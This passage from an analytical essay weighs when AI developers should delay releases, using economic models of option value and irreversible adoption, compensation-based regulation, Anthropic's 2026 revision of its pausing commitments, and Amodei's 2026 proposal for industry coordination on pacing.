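The missing option, delay, matters most for a safety margin, because a developer with a wide margin usually postpones a release rather than giving it up. Jones's second model can be extended to include delay. With γ = 2, an extinction risk of 4 per cent and AI that brings only growth, a two-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk to below about 3.8 per cent. If AI would also halve mortality, the delay has to reduce the risk to below about 2.8 per cent. Someone who rejects a ban because AI's benefits are enormous could therefore support a delay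 if people use the time to make AI safer. An online post that summarises and extends *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* also adds pauses to Jones's model. A coding error distorted the post's original results, and a correction in August 2025 reported that pausing is best in some cases.

### What waiting can teach

Waiting has option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. This value is larger when a release is hard to undo and when the developer will learn something that could change its decision.

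In the original three-state example, where crossing the threshold does 100 units of harm, learning the exact gap would be worth up to 3.7 units of further delay. If the developer could withdraw the model after only 10 units of harm, the expected losses from the three margins would be 2, 3.2 and 8. The developer would keep a 10-point margin, and learning the gap would be worth only 0.7 units of delay. In either case, waiting would have no option value if it revealed nothing.

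*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Industries can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have very harmful uses. In the paper's numerical example, the chance of such a disaster is 20 per cent, and if one is coming, it appears after 20 years on average. Half of the industries that have adopted the technology by then cannot switch back.

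By Bayes' rule, each year without a disaster lowers the probability of one, from 20 per cent at the start to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40. An industry should switch to a technology when its yearly gain from switching exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the technology if it proves harmful, so the industries that could do the least damage go first. A developer could copy this order by allowing low-risk uses early and keeping a wider margin for the rest.

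In this example, full adoption at the best pace takes about 40 years if the technology raises yearly growth from 2 per cent to 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 per cent. The best pace is slower for a more productive technology because damage in the model is proportional to the technology's power. Faster growth also moves more of the benefit into the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it. The effect reverses in industries where the damage would be smaller than the output. Acemoglu and Lensman note that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse.

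Their model assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover the harm only through use, and faster when use is wider. Under that assumption, the case for delay is much weaker.

A version of his two-period model with invented numbers shows why. Full use brings a benefit of 1 unit per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4 units. If the probability of harm is 30 per cent, using the technology in the first period loses 0.3 × 4 − 1 = 0.2 units on average, but it reveals whether the technology is harmful. If society can stop after discovering harm, the second period is worth 0.7 units on average, so immediate full use is best. Society should not start using the technology if it would be unable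 to stop. If the probability of harm is 20 per cent and use is irreversible, society does best to begin with about two-thirds of full use in the first period and add the rest only if no harm appears.

AI developers can measure many dangerous capabilities without releasing a model, but they may discover some kinds of misuse only once the public has access. Waiting is also more informative at some times than at others. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that time. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". On his account, the option value of slowing down has risen with the models' capabilities, although the benefits people lose by waiting have presumably risen too.

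### The case for paying for harm afterwards

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, objects to precautionary regulation on different grounds. She argues that risk management works when people know what could go wrong, and that nobody knows this for generative AI, which keeps changing and interacts with complicated human systems. Rules based on risk management cannot prevent harms nobody could have foreseen, so some harm is inevitable while society learns. She favours rules for particular uses, together with insurance and other ways of remedying harm afterwards, so that regulation does not discourage innovation.

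She is right that a safety margin does little against dangers that nobody has listed. Her approach also suits harms that stay small enough to repair. If a faulty program loses a customer's money, the company can pay it back and fix the program.

Compensation works less well for a catastrophe, because the victims may be dead and the damage may exceed everything the developer owns. A company with assets of 20 units can't pay for a loss of 100, so the threat of liability gives it no reason to count the other 80. As an earlier section showed, a developer that counts only 20 units of harm keeps the 10-point margin. Compulsory insurance could correct this if insurers covered the full loss and charged more for narrow margins.

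Insurers would then need the foresight that Howell considers impossible. Carpenter and colleagues point out that even a simple model of insurance losses requires some idea of what could go wrong. Their method of writing scenarios and asking underwriters to price them is one way to form that idea, and they expect it to restrain overreaction as well as complacency. A developer could use these prices when choosing a safety margin, so insurance may support precaution rather than replace it.

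### Anthropic's change on pausing

Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. On 24 February 2026 it stopped promising this unconditionally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies the company's main justification as a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on what every leading developer does. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if the company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

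*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written in a personal capacity, notes that earlier versions of the policy already allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones, so those commitments were weaker than they seemed.

The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make the same argument about its own. Anthropic must then delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. For now, a model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years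 of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

In the example's terms, r is close to zero under both conditions. A developer that is far ahead can wait without losing its lead, and a developer whose rivals are careful does little harm by losing its lead. The policy does not commit the developer to delay when competitors are both close and careless, as they are in the fourth state.

The reasoning is sound if r is large, but Anthropic itself judges whether it is, and it has a commercial interest in not waiting. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that others would pose the risk anyway, the policy requires it to analyse its competitors' capabilities and safeguards and get explicit approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has also said it will admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

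A narrow margin may also make rivals less careful. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company speeds up the whole field, though he believes it can also draw others towards better safety practices. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing to lead on safety gives others a reason to race, and that it could set an example from second place. If the 20-point margin raises the risk from rivals by s, the developer should compare p with 5 per cent plus r − s. Leaving out s makes the wide margin look worse than it is.

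### What an agreement changes

Two developers can each choose a narrow margin because each expects the other to. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a 30-point gap, and a developer with a wide margin has a 20 per cent chance of losing the lead to a careless rival, but only if the rival has a narrow margin. The table shows the first developer's expected loss, excluding any other harm from the rival's models.

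| First developer's margin | Rival keeps 20 points | Rival keeps 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 13 | 13 |
| 40 points | 28 | 8 |

The developer should match its rival's margin, whether the rival keeps 20 points or 40. Both pairs of choices are stable, but each developer loses 5 units less when both keep 40. They can reach that outcome without a different decision rule or better probabilities, but each needs a reason to believe the other will keep 40.

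Believing that the rival will wait may not be enough to keep a developer to the agreement if it gains by being first. If releasing early while the rival waited were worth 10 units in extra sales, the developer's loss in the top right cell would fall from 13 to 3, and it would do better to break the agreement. The agreement would then need inspection and penalties.

Under Amodei's proposal of September 2026, each leading company would first give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, so that they could check whether it was following its stated practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time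 well. He also thinks coordination would let companies take this time without sacrificing commercial advantage.

An agreement among competitors to wait changes the loss from delay as well as r. A cautious developer's losses include business that goes to competitors, which it would keep if they waited too. If an agreement halved the delay losses in the original example, from 1, 3 and 8 units to 0.5, 1.5 and 4, the developer would switch to the 40-point margin when the probability of a 30-point gap passed 2.5 per cent instead of 5. Patients waiting for a new treatment would not benefit from this saving, so a public authority should not count it as a gain to society. An agreement that preserves everyone's commercial position also suits the leading companies, which is a reason to let outsiders judge its terms.

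Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the plan and said his company would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed it too. He said research was unlikely to slow down, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. An agreement that covered only releases would leave the companies racing to train stronger models and would not prevent accidents during testing.

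Governments were less willing. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei himself insists that China must not overtake the United States and its allies. He also supports restricting China's access to advanced chips. These restrictions could make a slowdown safer for American companies by lengthening their lead, but they may also make China less willing to join.

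In his November essay, Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he argues for legislation that would include speed limits on self-improving AI. He reports that evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. They can tell a rival whether Anthropic is keeping its commitments, but Anthropic needs the same information about its rivals before it can treat r as small.
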